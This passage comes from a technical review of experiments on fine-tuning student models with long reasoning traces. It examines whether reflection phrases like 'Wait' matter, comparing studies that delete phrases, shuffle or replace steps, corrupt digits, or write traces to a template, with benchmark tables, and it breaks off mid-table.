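If we delete only the word from the demonstrations, the recalculation of 17 × 4 still follows 398 just as often, but with nothing in between. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to match the frequencies in its training data. A student that learns them perfectly will therefore start a check without any phrase 30.5% of the time, so P(phrase) = 0 and P(check | no phrase) = 0.305. It checks exactly as often as a student trained on the original traces.

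The phrase may still cause checking in the student trained on the original traces, because a model can depend on a habit that it would not have needed with different training data. If it does, preventing that student from writing the phrase would reduce the rate of checking from 0.305 to 0.05. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports a similar intervention, in which software stops a trained model from producing such words as it answers.

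The same three probabilities fit a model in which the word has no effect on checking. Suppose an internal state of doubt arises 30% of the time. Whenever it does, the model writes "Wait" and then checks with probability 0.9, and it would have checked just as often without the word. Blocking the word would leave the overall rate of checking at 0.305. Deleting phrases from the training data cannot distinguish these two models, because either way a student trained without the phrases can learn to check at the original rate.

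The way a student picks its tokens can also upset the equality. Du and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This favours tokens that were already likely. If one token with probability 0.7 continues the solution without a check and "Wait" has the remaining 0.3, sampling at this temperature lowers the probability of "Wait" to 0.23. But a student trained without the phrase might begin its checks in many different ways. If ten possible first tokens have a probability of 0.03 each, their total falls to 0.10. This student could then check less than half as often during the test, even though it had learned the same overall rate. Some of any loss after deletion might therefore come from the sampling settings and disappear at a temperature of 1.

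Accuracy is an insensitive measure of such changes. Suppose each problem has one point where a check could help, and checking there raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points. A student whose rate of checking fell from 0.305 to 0.05 would lose most of its checks, but its accuracy would fall by only 0.255 × 5, or about 1.3 points. That loss would probably have been too small to detect on Li and colleagues' benchmarks. A benefit of only 5 points per check is plausible, since *First Try Matters* found that most reflections only confirm an earlier answer.

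### Other explanations for a small drop

Li and colleagues' phrase list has gaps, so the student may still have seen many signals of backtracking. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) counts even "no" as a marker of backtracking, and the long solution to the problem about integers contains the line "Wait, no, n = 100 is a separate point". Deleting only the listed phrase, "Wait", leaves a line that begins with "no", which still signals an objection. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where models acquire the word "wait", acknowledges the same limitation in its own counts.

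Models also differ in how they usually word self-corrections. To count self-corrections in several models that reason about images, *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had to use a separate list of phrases for nearly every model. The list for GPT-5.4 includes "revising" and "reconsidering", the one for Kimi-K3 includes "need verify", and for Gemini3-Flash the researchers looked for bold headings with words such as "revisit" or "mistake". With so many alternatives, it is hard to rule out that a student replaced "Wait" with another word.

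The student may also have known how to check its work before fine-tuning, perhaps from reasoning text in its pretraining data. The demonstrations would then mainly prompt it to use that ability more often, and many kinds of long trace might work. Several results fit this explanation. Du and colleagues needed only 20 traces to get Qwen2.5-32B past their threshold for reasoning, but when they fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions the same way, neither did better than the comparison model. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces had about the same effect on OlympiadBench as giving the student 2 to 16 attempts at each problem before fine-tuning and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The student could evidently already produce the correct solutions. A model that learned less about checking in pretraining might depend more on the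 phrases, but neither team ran the deletion test on such a model.

Deletion may also have had little effect because it removed little text. The listed phrases probably make up between 1% and 2% of the text, judging by how often Li and colleagues' student wrote them and assuming the single words are the most common.

However, as Ding and colleagues argued, such words influence training more than their number suggests. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on each token when they trained models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the gpt-oss-120b data, the hardest tokens to predict included "Wait", "Actually" and "Check". The average loss on a representative group of such words fell from 4.08 before training to 1.78 afterwards, which corresponds to typical probabilities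 of about 2% and 17%. The overall loss on that data levelled off at around 0.6, so late in training one of these words contributed about three times as much loss as an average token. At that rate, phrases that make up 1% to 2% of the text would account for 3% to 6% of the loss. This is still a small share, but a small share of the loss doesn't prove that a word has little influence on what the student writes next.

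### Necessity, sufficiency and speed

A deletion test checks whether the phrases are necessary to reach a given accuracy after a given amount of training. On Du and colleagues' evidence, the ten most common ones aren't, at least for a large Qwen2.5 model learning from QwQ's traces. The test doesn't show whether the phrases are sufficient to improve a model, because a student could do well without them and still gain something from plain solutions with the phrases added. Testing that requires adding the phrases to plain solutions and training on the result.

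The phrases might also help a student learn faster. Many kinds of check begin with "wait", so a student could learn when to write it from relatively few examples and learn what follows it separately. Without the word, the student has to learn when to recalculate a product, test an endpoint or reread the question, each with its own opening. Both students might reach the same final score, but the one trained without the phrases could take longer.

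Neither deletion experiment could have shown whether the phrases help a student learn faster. Du and colleagues tested each student only after 50 steps. By then the student trained on intact traces seems to have stopped improving, since another 50 steps did not raise its score. They trained students on 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 intact traces, but deleted the phrases only from the full set of 50. If the phrases let a student pass the threshold with 20 traces instead of 40, the comparison at 50 would show no difference. Li and colleagues also used a single amount of data. Measuring learning speed would require testing students trained with and without the phrases repeatedly during training, or training them on several smaller sets.

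### Separating the phrases from the checks

An experiment that could settle more of these questions would vary the phrases and the checks independently. It needs four versions of every demonstration. For the running example, they could look like this:

| | Check kept | Check removed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase kept | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. | 17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. Wait, the answer is therefore 408. |
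| Phrase removed | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Now, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. | 17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. Now, the answer is therefore 408. |

In the versions without a check, the writer gets 17 × 4 right the first time, because otherwise the demonstrations would end in wrong answers. "Now" replaces "Wait" to keep the length the same. It is common and usually introduces an ordinary step, so it should be a poor signal that a check is coming, but a student might still learn to use it as one. Adding a version with no replacement word would help rule this out.

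Comparing the two versions with checks repeats the deletion test. If the student benefits from the conversational wording alone, "Wait" should also help in the versions without checks. To test whether "Wait" helps only when a check follows, the researcher compares its benefit in traces with checks to its benefit in traces without them.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) shows why the versions must match in length. It removed self-reflection from 12,000 long traces, which it describes as deleting keywords such as "wait" and "but wait". The average trace shrank from 11,593 tokens to 328, so the edit must have removed nearly all of the reasoning too. The student's score fell from 34.0% to 5.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 61.8% on MATH500. Another student was trained only on traces that were already shorter than 2,048 tokens, with their reflection intact. These averaged 1,343 tokens, and the student scored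 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.2% on MATH500. Much of the drop therefore occurred with shorter traces even when the phrases stayed, although this student also had fewer examples to learn from. This makes the large drop as hard to attribute to the phrases as the small one that Li and colleagues found.

Neutral filler can keep the length constant when an edit removes more than a word. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) trained models on traces divided into attempts and short summaries of their outcomes. As a control, the researchers replaced every summary token with a meaningless symbol, which preserved the length and the amount of computation. Models trained on either version outperformed an ordinary fine-tuned model, but the real summaries produced a larger gain. A similar control would show how much of a check's benefit comes from its content.

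The researcher would also have to count phrases and revisions separately in the students' answers. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) provides suitable rules for counting revisions. A step counts as a successful repair only if it exposes an error in an earlier result and corrects it. Recomputing a value and getting the same number does not count, and neither does reaffirming a mistake. Words such as "check" and "verify" can serve as hints, but the label depends on what happened to the result.

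A test of this kind is feasible. Let σ again be the standard deviation between runs, and n the number of runs for each of the four versions. The overall effect of the phrase, averaged over traces with and without checks, has a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is 1.9 points, as Li and colleagues' three deletion results loosely suggest, four runs per version would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 3.3 points. Li and colleagues took 20 hours on eight H100 processors to fine-tune their student on 17,000 traces. At that rate, 16 runs with 4,618 traces each would take less than four days, plus the time for testing. The difference between the phrase's benefit in traces with checks and its benefit in traces without them has a standard error twice as large, so measuring it with the same precision would require four times as many runs. The experiment would then need to be repeated with students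 from outside the Qwen2.5 family.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *First Try Matters* varied the number of reflections by cutting traces off after successive candidate answers, which changed the checks, the phrases and the length together. Li and colleagues come closer by deleting phrases in some experiments and whole reasoning steps in others, with the same traces and student. But removing steps also removed phrases and shortened the traces. Nobody seems to have trained a student on correct, full-length demonstrations in which "Wait" appears as often as usual but no check follows it.

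## Training on demonstrations with steps shuffled, deleted or replaced

Li and colleagues edited the same 4,618 solutions they had used to test phrase deletion, putting steps in the wrong order or replacing them with steps from solutions to other problems. A trace edited this way can keep every "wait" and still make no sense. Most of the students trained on these traces still wrote reflection phrases, and some wrote more than the student trained on intact traces. But once the edits affected two thirds of the steps, most or all of the improvement from training disappeared.

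### Three ways to edit the steps

Li and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, divide each trace into steps. It started a new step wherever the reasoning stopped being linear, for example to backtrack, check something or reflect, so many steps probably begin with a reflection phrase. A separate written solution, which the team did not edit, followed the trace in each demonstration.

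Researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of the reasoning steps in the demonstrations. Suppose a trace has three steps: "17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398", "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" and "Let me check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17". Deleting or replacing 33% of the steps could remove the correction, and shuffling them could put the check first.

| Edit | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the steps | Let me check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. |
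| Delete one step | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Let me check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17. |
| Replace one step | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Alternatively, count the triangles that share a side. Let me check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17. |

The replacement steps came from other traces in the training set, all of which had reached correct answers. Each step made sense on its own but often belonged to a different branch of mathematics.

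The next table gives each student's average score on MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. For comparison, the student trained on intact traces averaged 66.3 and the untrained student 54.2.

| Share of steps edited | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

Every increase in the share of edited steps lowered the score, for all three types of edit. Editing 67% or 100% of the steps lowered it by 9 to 22 points, more than twice the standard error of about 4 points, and chance is unlikely to have produced the same downward trend three times. Deleting more of the reflection phrases did not consistently lower the score.

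The fully shuffled student still averaged 1.9 points more than the untrained one. That advantage comes from AIME and AMC, where it solved three more problems in total. Across all 1,244 problems, it solved about 775 and the untrained student about 777, so shuffling seems to have removed the whole benefit of training.

Some students did worse than the untrained model, which may have little to do with structure. When all the steps are deleted, the student trains only on the written-out solution and learns to answer briefly. It averaged 620 tokens per AIME answer, fewer than before training. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems, and its average score fell to 43.8. Short solutions evidently hurt this model even when no steps have been removed.

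### What the students wrote

Li and colleagues counted the tokens and reflection phrases in the students' answers. On AIME 2024 the results were as follows.

| Training traces | Tokens per answer | Phrases per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13,088 | 143 | 40.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 16,221 | 201 | 26.7 |
| 100% shuffled | 18,054 | 210 | 23.3 |
| 67% deleted | 6,798 | 90 | 26.7 |
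| 100% deleted | 620 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 67% replaced | 12,864 | 165 | 20.0 |
| 100% replaced | 5,304 | 44 | 10.0 |

Deleting steps shortens the student's answers, so a lower score could be due to length alone, as the team acknowledges. Replacing 67% of the steps avoids this problem. The student trained on those traces wrote about as much as the one trained on intact traces and used slightly more reflection phrases, but scored half as well on AIME. On OlympiadBench, which has far more problems, the student trained on replaced steps averaged 6,990 tokens and 80 reflection phrases per answer and scored 46.0. The student trained on intact traces averaged 7,234 tokens and 77 phrases and scored 58.5. The untrained student, which wrote almost no reflection phrases, scored 47.6.

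This is the strongest evidence that reflection phrases are not enough to improve reasoning, because a student model can learn to write them at the usual rate, in answers of the usual length, and still not improve.

The phrases also lost their function in the students' answers. When trained on shuffled steps, students opened over 92% of their responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was no earlier reasoning to question. The students referred to calculations and cases they had never introduced. Students trained on replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or propose a different approach before trying any.

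The 92% figure may simply mean that the student learned how its training examples began. If a trace has k steps, and all but the original first step begin with a reflection phrase, a random order puts a phrase at the start with probability (k − 1)/k. That is about 92% for 12 or 13 steps, though Li and colleagues do not report the number of steps per trace.

If the trigger hypothesis were right and writing "Wait" were enough to produce useful checking, reordering the steps should have caused little loss. The large loss is evidence against this. A weaker version could still be true, in which "Wait" helps only when the text before it contains something worth checking. Shuffling cannot rule this out because it removes that condition.

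Replacing all the steps also made the student's answers about equally long regardless of difficulty, averaging between 5,137 and 5,407 tokens on the four benchmarks. The student trained on intact traces wrote nearly four times as much on AIME as on MATH500. A student that learns from reasoning unrelated to the question apparently stops adjusting the length of its reasoning to the question.

### Wrong answers and corrupted digits

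To compare the effects of structure and content, Li and colleagues also needed edits that changed the content but left the steps in place. In one test, they trained a student on about 4,600 traces that ended in wrong answers. It averaged 63.1, only 3.2 points less than the student trained on correct traces. However, the wrong-answer traces were not edited copies of the correct ones. QwQ may have produced wrong answers because the problems were harder, so the training sets could differ in more than their answers.

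In another test, the team replaced digits in correct traces with random ones, which can produce statements such as "1+1=3". The student averaged 64.5 with 20% of the digits replaced, 64.2 with 50%, 62.0 with 70% and 2.7 with 100%.

The sudden collapse between 70% and 100% has a simple possible explanation. Suppose the team selects a share q of the digits and gives each one a new value between 0 and 9 at random. One time in ten, the new digit is the same as the old one. Each position therefore contains the right digit with probability

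1 − q + q/10 = 1 − 0.9q,

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability q/10.

| Share of digits replaced | Probability of the right digit | Probability of each wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, most are wrong, but the right digit is still more than five times as likely as any other. A student that learns these frequencies and usually writes its most probable token will still tend to write the right digit. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the training text gives no information about which is right. If this explanation is correct, the 70% result shows that a student can learn from noisy numbers, not that the numbers are unimportant.

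The result at 100% clearly limits the claim that structure matters and content does not. Every word, phrase and step was still in its original place, yet the student scored more than 50 points below the untrained model, a far larger drop than any edit to the steps caused. However, a low score after an extreme edit doesn't show which ability the edit damaged. This student may still be able to reason and have only learned to write random numbers. Likewise, a student trained on shuffled steps may have learned to open with "Wait" but retain abilities that its answers no longer show.

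The February 2025 version of the paper has the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li and colleagues dropped it from the version they published that November in *Findings of EMNLP*, a conference series. The published version also omits the 2.7 result, and its graph of the edits stops at about 70%, which leaves out the results for editing all the steps. In the conclusion, they changed "the key" to learning to "a key", and they added a limitations section warning that the findings may not apply to large-scale distillation. But the introduction still describes structure as critical "rather than the content of individual reasoning steps". They give no reason for the changes.

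### How far structure and content come apart

With a third of the steps edited, there is no sign that steps matter more than phrases. The average was 63.0 with all the listed phrases deleted, 62.3 with a third of the steps either shuffled or deleted, and 63.7 with a third replaced. The number of problems solved, again out of 1,244, follows a similar pattern.

| Edit | Problems solved (approximate) |
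|---|---|
| None | 883 |
| 33% of steps deleted | 869 |
| 33% of steps replaced | 860 |
| Wrong final answers | 861 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 841 |
| All listed phrases deleted | 841 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 837 |

Deleting a third of the steps removes roughly a third of the text, while deleting the phrases removes very little, so deleting the phrases did more damage relative to the amount of text removed. The phrases may still not be especially valuable. Long traces are repetitive, so a student model may lose little when a few steps are removed, and the differences are small enough that they could partly be due to chance.

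The contrast appears at higher levels of editing. Replacing 70% of the digits left an average score of 62.0, while editing 67% of the steps left between 52.0 and 57.2. But these percentages are hard to compare, because 70% of the digits is much less text than 67% of the steps. A fairer test would match the edits by the number of tokens they change. It could also include a control that moves or deletes ordinary sentences without regard to step boundaries.

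A more basic difficulty is that both kinds of edit change structure and content together. In the shuffled example above, the first line checks 408 before any calculation has produced it, so a student trained on this example practises stating a result it has not worked out. Phrases like "this case" also lose their meaning if the case comes later. Shuffling changes content even when the wording stays the same, because much of a sentence's meaning depends on the sentences before it.

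Corrupting the digits breaks the connections between steps, even though the steps stay in order. If the correction ends in 731 and the next line checks 950, the check no longer applies to the result. With 70% of the digits replaced, a two-digit number stays the same only about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37), so most of these connections must be broken. The student still lost only about 4 points.

If structure means that each step uses the results of earlier ones, this experiment suggests that a student model can still learn when much of it is missing from the training data. The corrupted traces still preserve the sequence of moves (calculate, doubt, recalculate, check) and the words and symbols that show what each move is about. Replacing steps destroys both, which may be why it hurt performance most.

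### Correctness and familiarity

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer another possible reason why content errors do so little harm. In *Shape of Thought*, they argue that it matters how closely the training text resembles what the student would write itself. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an instruction-following model from Google, solve training problems many times, collected solutions with right and wrong final answers, and compared these with solutions written by people. All of them were ordinary worked solutions, much shorter than QwQ's traces.

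On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions and 40% after training on its wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues estimated how familiar each kind of text was to the student from its loss at the start of training, which was higher on human solutions. Human solutions became better training data when the larger model paraphrased them. For example, Gemma-2-9B scored 30% on MATH500 after training on the originals and 37% after training on the paraphrases. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals, so they may have helped in some other way as well.

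The final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of a solution. The researchers read ten wrong-answer solutions from the 27-billion-parameter model and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten solutions with correct answers had fundamental flaws. Li and colleagues' test with wrong answers may therefore have changed much less of the content than its name suggests.

To test how much error a student model tolerates, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mix. The table shows its best MATH500 accuracy during each training run.

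| Training solutions | Accuracy | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Model, 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Model, 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Model, 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| Model, 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

All the model-written solutions were about equally familiar to the student, but accuracy fell from 23% to 8% as the share of flawed ones grew. Correctness therefore matters when familiarity stays the same. The same was true on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

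Unfamiliar text could also explain part of the damage from shuffling, since a student model would probably assign a low probability to a solution that begins with "Wait". Li and colleagues did not measure the loss on their edited traces. But replacing 70% of the digits with random ones did little harm, even though random digits are also very hard to predict, so unfamiliarity alone is not a sufficient explanation.

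### Structure as a tree

Later researchers have tried to measure structure directly. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool, LCoT2Tree, that turns a reasoning trace into a tree, with a branch for each new approach. They then trained a graph neural network, a model that takes graphs such as trees as input, to predict whether the final answer was correct.

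Patterns of exploration, backtracking and verification strongly predicted success or failure across a range of tasks and models. Failed attempts typically branched too much. The trees also helped to choose the best of several answers to the same question.

Jiang and colleagues analyzed traces that models had already written, and did not use the trees to test what a student model learns from its training data. Branching also may not have caused the failures, because harder problems probably lead a model to try more approaches and also make a wrong answer more likely.

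### Structure as transitions between kinds of step

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, look at which kinds of step tend to follow one another. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct sorted each move from one step to the next into four categories: normal operation, deep reasoning, self-reflection and self-exploration. The researchers call the last three "bonds", by analogy with chemistry. For any two kinds of move a and b, they estimate

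P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times any move follows a).

They use the resulting table of probabilities to measure a teacher's reasoning structure, and they compare two teachers by calculating the correlation between their tables. For strong reasoning models, the correlation was above 0.9.

They then tested whether students learn these patterns or merely the words that accompany them. They edited traces from QwQ-32B and trained students on between 1,000 and 20,000 of them. The main text describes one edited dataset with the keywords replaced by synonyms and another with all of them removed, but according to the appendix, both used synonyms. "Wait" became "hold on" in one and "let's slow down" in the other, and "alternatively" became "as an alternative" or "as another option". The results graph also labels both datasets as replacements.

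Chen and colleagues conclude that the original words speed up learning but are not essential, because students trained on the edited traces performed comparably after enough training. They show the scores only in a graph. Their result is some of the first evidence on learning speed, which the deletion experiments could not measure. But if both datasets used synonyms, they still contained reflection phrases, so the experiment would show that the exact wording is replaceable but not whether a student needs any such phrase at all.

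Another of their analyses suggests that the words do affect the student model. They compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and looked for features that were especially active during reasoning. Many of these features responded mainly to a few words, such as "Maybe", "But" and "Alternatively". The researchers interpret such features as signs of the behaviour behind the words, but the features could equally reflect the words themselves.

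Their best evidence for structure comes from Mole-Syn, a method that copies a teacher's pattern of moves without copying its text. A program chooses each next kind of move at random, using the teacher's probabilities, and an ordinary instruction-following model writes the steps. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 examples of each type and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

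| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.3 |
| Solutions from an ordinary Qwen model | 27.8 |
| Solutions written to QwQ's pattern of moves | 32.3 |
| QwQ's own traces | 35.7 |

Solutions written to follow QwQ's reasoning pattern gave the student about two thirds of the improvement it got from QwQ's own traces, while ordinary solutions gave it about a quarter. The pattern therefore seems to help a student even when another model writes the solutions. However, asking a model to include self-reflection is likely to produce reflection phrases, and following the pattern may also make solutions longer. Either could account for some of the gain.

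### Two teachers with similar patterns

The correlation between tables is a crude measure. Chen and colleagues report that it can reach 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, yet the Llama-3.1-8B base model averaged 19.5 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 33.7 after training on gpt-oss-120b's. They infer that small differences in structure have large effects, but the important difference may also lie in something the tables do not capture.

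In April 2026, Li, Xi and colleagues compared the same two teachers on about 500,000 mathematics problems, using only traces with correct answers. All four student models did better when trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b, by about 5 points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama3.1-8B. The team also used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label the steps in 100 traces from each teacher as proposing an idea, deducing something from earlier steps, verifying or backtracking.

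| | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Verify or backtrack | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |

More often than the other teacher, DeepSeek-R1 moves from one idea to the next without working either out, and its students picked up the habit. The team considers this the main reason for the students' lower scores. Yet the correlation between the two teachers' shares of proposals, deductions and other steps is 0.97, so the difference would hardly show up on the other team's measure.

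Verification and backtracking together account for less than 5% of the steps from either teacher. Traces from gpt-oss-120b, the better teacher, contain less of both, so its advantage is hard to attribute to more reflection. Checking may still be useful, since a single successful check can rescue a solution.

Li, Xi and colleagues also deleted 10% of the steps at random from every trace and trained new students on the results. Scores fell clearly more with gpt-oss-120b's traces than with DeepSeek-R1's traces, where they barely fell and sometimes rose. The one student they tested with 20% and 30% of steps deleted showed the same difference. They conclude that many of DeepSeek-R1's steps are redundant. This may help explain why the earlier team could delete a third of QwQ's steps with little effect on scores, because how much a missing step matters depends on how many other steps rely on it.

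In a final experiment, the team ranked DeepSeek-R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 on five benchmarks after training on all the traces, 59.6 after training on the half with the lowest share of such steps, and 56.2 after training on the half with the highest. Trace length does not seem to explain the difference, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5. Traces with more of these phrases were therefore worse training data, at least when DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher.

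The team chose among whole traces and did not edit them, so the result does not show that the words themselves did any harm. The researchers use the words as a sign of excessive branching, but their measure of branching depends partly on the words. The instructions for labelling steps list "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as key signs of a proposal. If those words were deleted from a trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 might label its steps differently, and its structure would appear different even though the mathematics was the same.

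## Writing the phrases into demonstrations that lacked them

Deletion tests remove reflection phrases from a reasoning model's traces. In 2025 two teams tried the reverse, adding the phrases to solutions written by people or by models that do not ordinarily reason at length. In April Lippmann and Yang reported that models trained on such modified solutions did nearly as well as models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In July Du and colleagues reported that thousands of modified solutions were worse training data than 50 traces from QwQ.

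### Traces written to a template

Lippmann and Yang first counted the pivots, or reflection phrases, in 16,710 successful R1 traces. The average trace had 19 that mark a realization, 16 that open another approach, one or two that announce a check, and 68 that draw ideas together. The last group includes even "Therefore", so many of the pivots are probably ordinary connecting words that could appear in any mathematical argument.

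They then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with no special training in long reasoning. GPT-4o had to restate the problem, explore possible solutions, verify results and combine its findings, starting each new stage with a pivot. The prompt gave examples of all four kinds, from "Wait" to "Putting this together". It also called for short sentences, open admissions of confusion and as much backtracking as possible. For the running example, GPT-4o might write:

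> I need 17 × 24. What if I split 24 into 20 and 4? That gives 340 + 58 = 398. Let me double-check: 17 × 4 is 68. Wait, so it's 408. Putting this together, the answer is 408.

The team gave GPT-4o and R1 up to five attempts at each of 31,586 questions, mostly in mathematics but also in science, logic and coding, and kept each model's first correct trace for each question. This left 18,242 traces from GPT-4o and 25,802 from R1. The team then dropped the questions GPT-4o had missed from R1's set so that both sets were the same size. The templated traces averaged 2,101 tokens and 89 pivots, and R1's averaged 2,521 tokens and 93 pivots, although the team describes these figures as illustrative.

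The largest student was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives its scores on two mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 76.8 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| Templated GPT-4o traces | 83.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
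| Templated traces with wrong answers | 80.2 | 26.7 | 51.3 |
| Questions and answers without traces | 78.8 | 20.0 | 49.8 |

The templated traces gave the 32B student 54% of the improvement that R1's traces gave on MATH500, 82% on AIME and 56% on GPQA. The gap is only two problems on AIME, but on MATH500 it is 28 problems, about two and a half standard errors, so R1's traces seem to be better training data for this student.

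On MATH500, the gap between templated traces and R1's was narrower for the smaller students. Ministral 8B rose from 52.8 to 77.0 with templated traces and to 78.2 with R1's, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 36.4 to 64.2 with templated traces and to 68.4 with R1's. On AIME, Ministral went from solving 3 problems to solving 10 with either kind of trace, while Llama went from 2 to 5 with templated traces and to 7 with R1's.

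### What the template can take credit for

Lippmann and Yang's experiment lacks an important control, a student trained on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions without the template. The students trained only on questions and answers are a poor substitute, because their training data contained no working. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from training on 18,242 correct worked solutions, whatever their style.

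GPT-4o's own scores give some reason to suspect this. With the template in its prompt, GPT-4o improved from 75.4 to 81.2 on MATH500, but only from 4 to 5 problems solved on AIME. The 32B student trained on its traces solved 14 and the 8B student solved 10, even though GPT-4o was using the same style they had copied when it solved 5. Training must have contributed something besides the style, such as exposure to solutions filtered for correctness or a habit of writing longer answers.

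Ordinary solutions might also have done harm. Training on short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT lowered the average score of Li and colleagues' student by about 10 points. If plain GPT-4o solutions had a similar effect, the template would have helped more than a comparison with the untrained student suggests. Only the missing control could settle this, and nobody appears to have run it.

Even with that control, the result would not isolate the effect of the phrases, because the template also added stages, backtracking and a conversational tone, and probably made the solutions longer. That would take another set of GPT-4o traces with the same stages and checks but no pivots.

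Lippmann and Yang write that they "do not claim that style alone improves reasoning", but they do call style essential. The experiment cannot show this either. Showing it would require a student that failed to improve after learning from equally correct reasoning in a plain style.

Their test with wrong answers is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini supplied a false answer in the same format as the true one, such as 9.11 for 9.9, and the reasoning before it stayed sound. In the running example, the trace would work out 408 and then give the answer as 418. Students trained on these traces still beat their untrained versions, but on MATH500 they kept only 41% to 52% of the improvement from templated traces with correct answers. For the 32B student, the advantage over training without traces was seven MATH500 problems and two AIME problems, which could be chance. (The GPQA scores in this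 part of the study do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198, while those in the main comparison do, so the team may have scored the two sets differently.)

Wrong answers that arise naturally do much less damage. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained some student models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on right ones. Students also improved on the problems for which they had seen only wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6% on its training problems, compared with 36.4% after training on right solutions.

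The difference may arise because the answer in a naturally wrong solution usually follows from an earlier mistake, so the student still learns to report what it has worked out. A swapped answer contradicts the working, and a student that copies this habit can work out 408 and then report something else. If so, the students learned more from the templated reasoning than their scores show.

### Prompted, edited and human solutions

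Du and colleagues also tried to get long reasoning from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a prompt similar to the GPT-4o template, they asked for self-doubt, trial and error, and a check of the final answer, with phrases such as "Hold on, let me backtrack". The model attempted each of 50 problems 1,024 times. Only about 5% of its answers were both correct and between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long. When the team added 20 QwQ traces to the prompt as examples, the share rose to about 10%.

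The team then had the same model edit the solutions from the prompt with examples. One instruction was to insert at least three to five checks, with wording such as "Wait, something seems off here". Another was to merge each solution with an incorrect one, so that the result contained several mistakes that were then corrected.

Finally, volunteers who had all competed in mathematics wrote solutions to the 50 problems, starting with a detailed account of their thinking, and revised them three times. In the first revision they added headings, including "But wait..." for a mistake or obstacle and "Let's try another approach" for what followed. In the second they added simple special cases, and in the third they put the steps in the order a person might discover them.

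The student in every case was the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and the test was Comp-Math-24-25.

| Training data | Traces | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted for doubt and checking | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26% | 14.84% |
| Qwen, same prompt with QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.49% | 14.45% |
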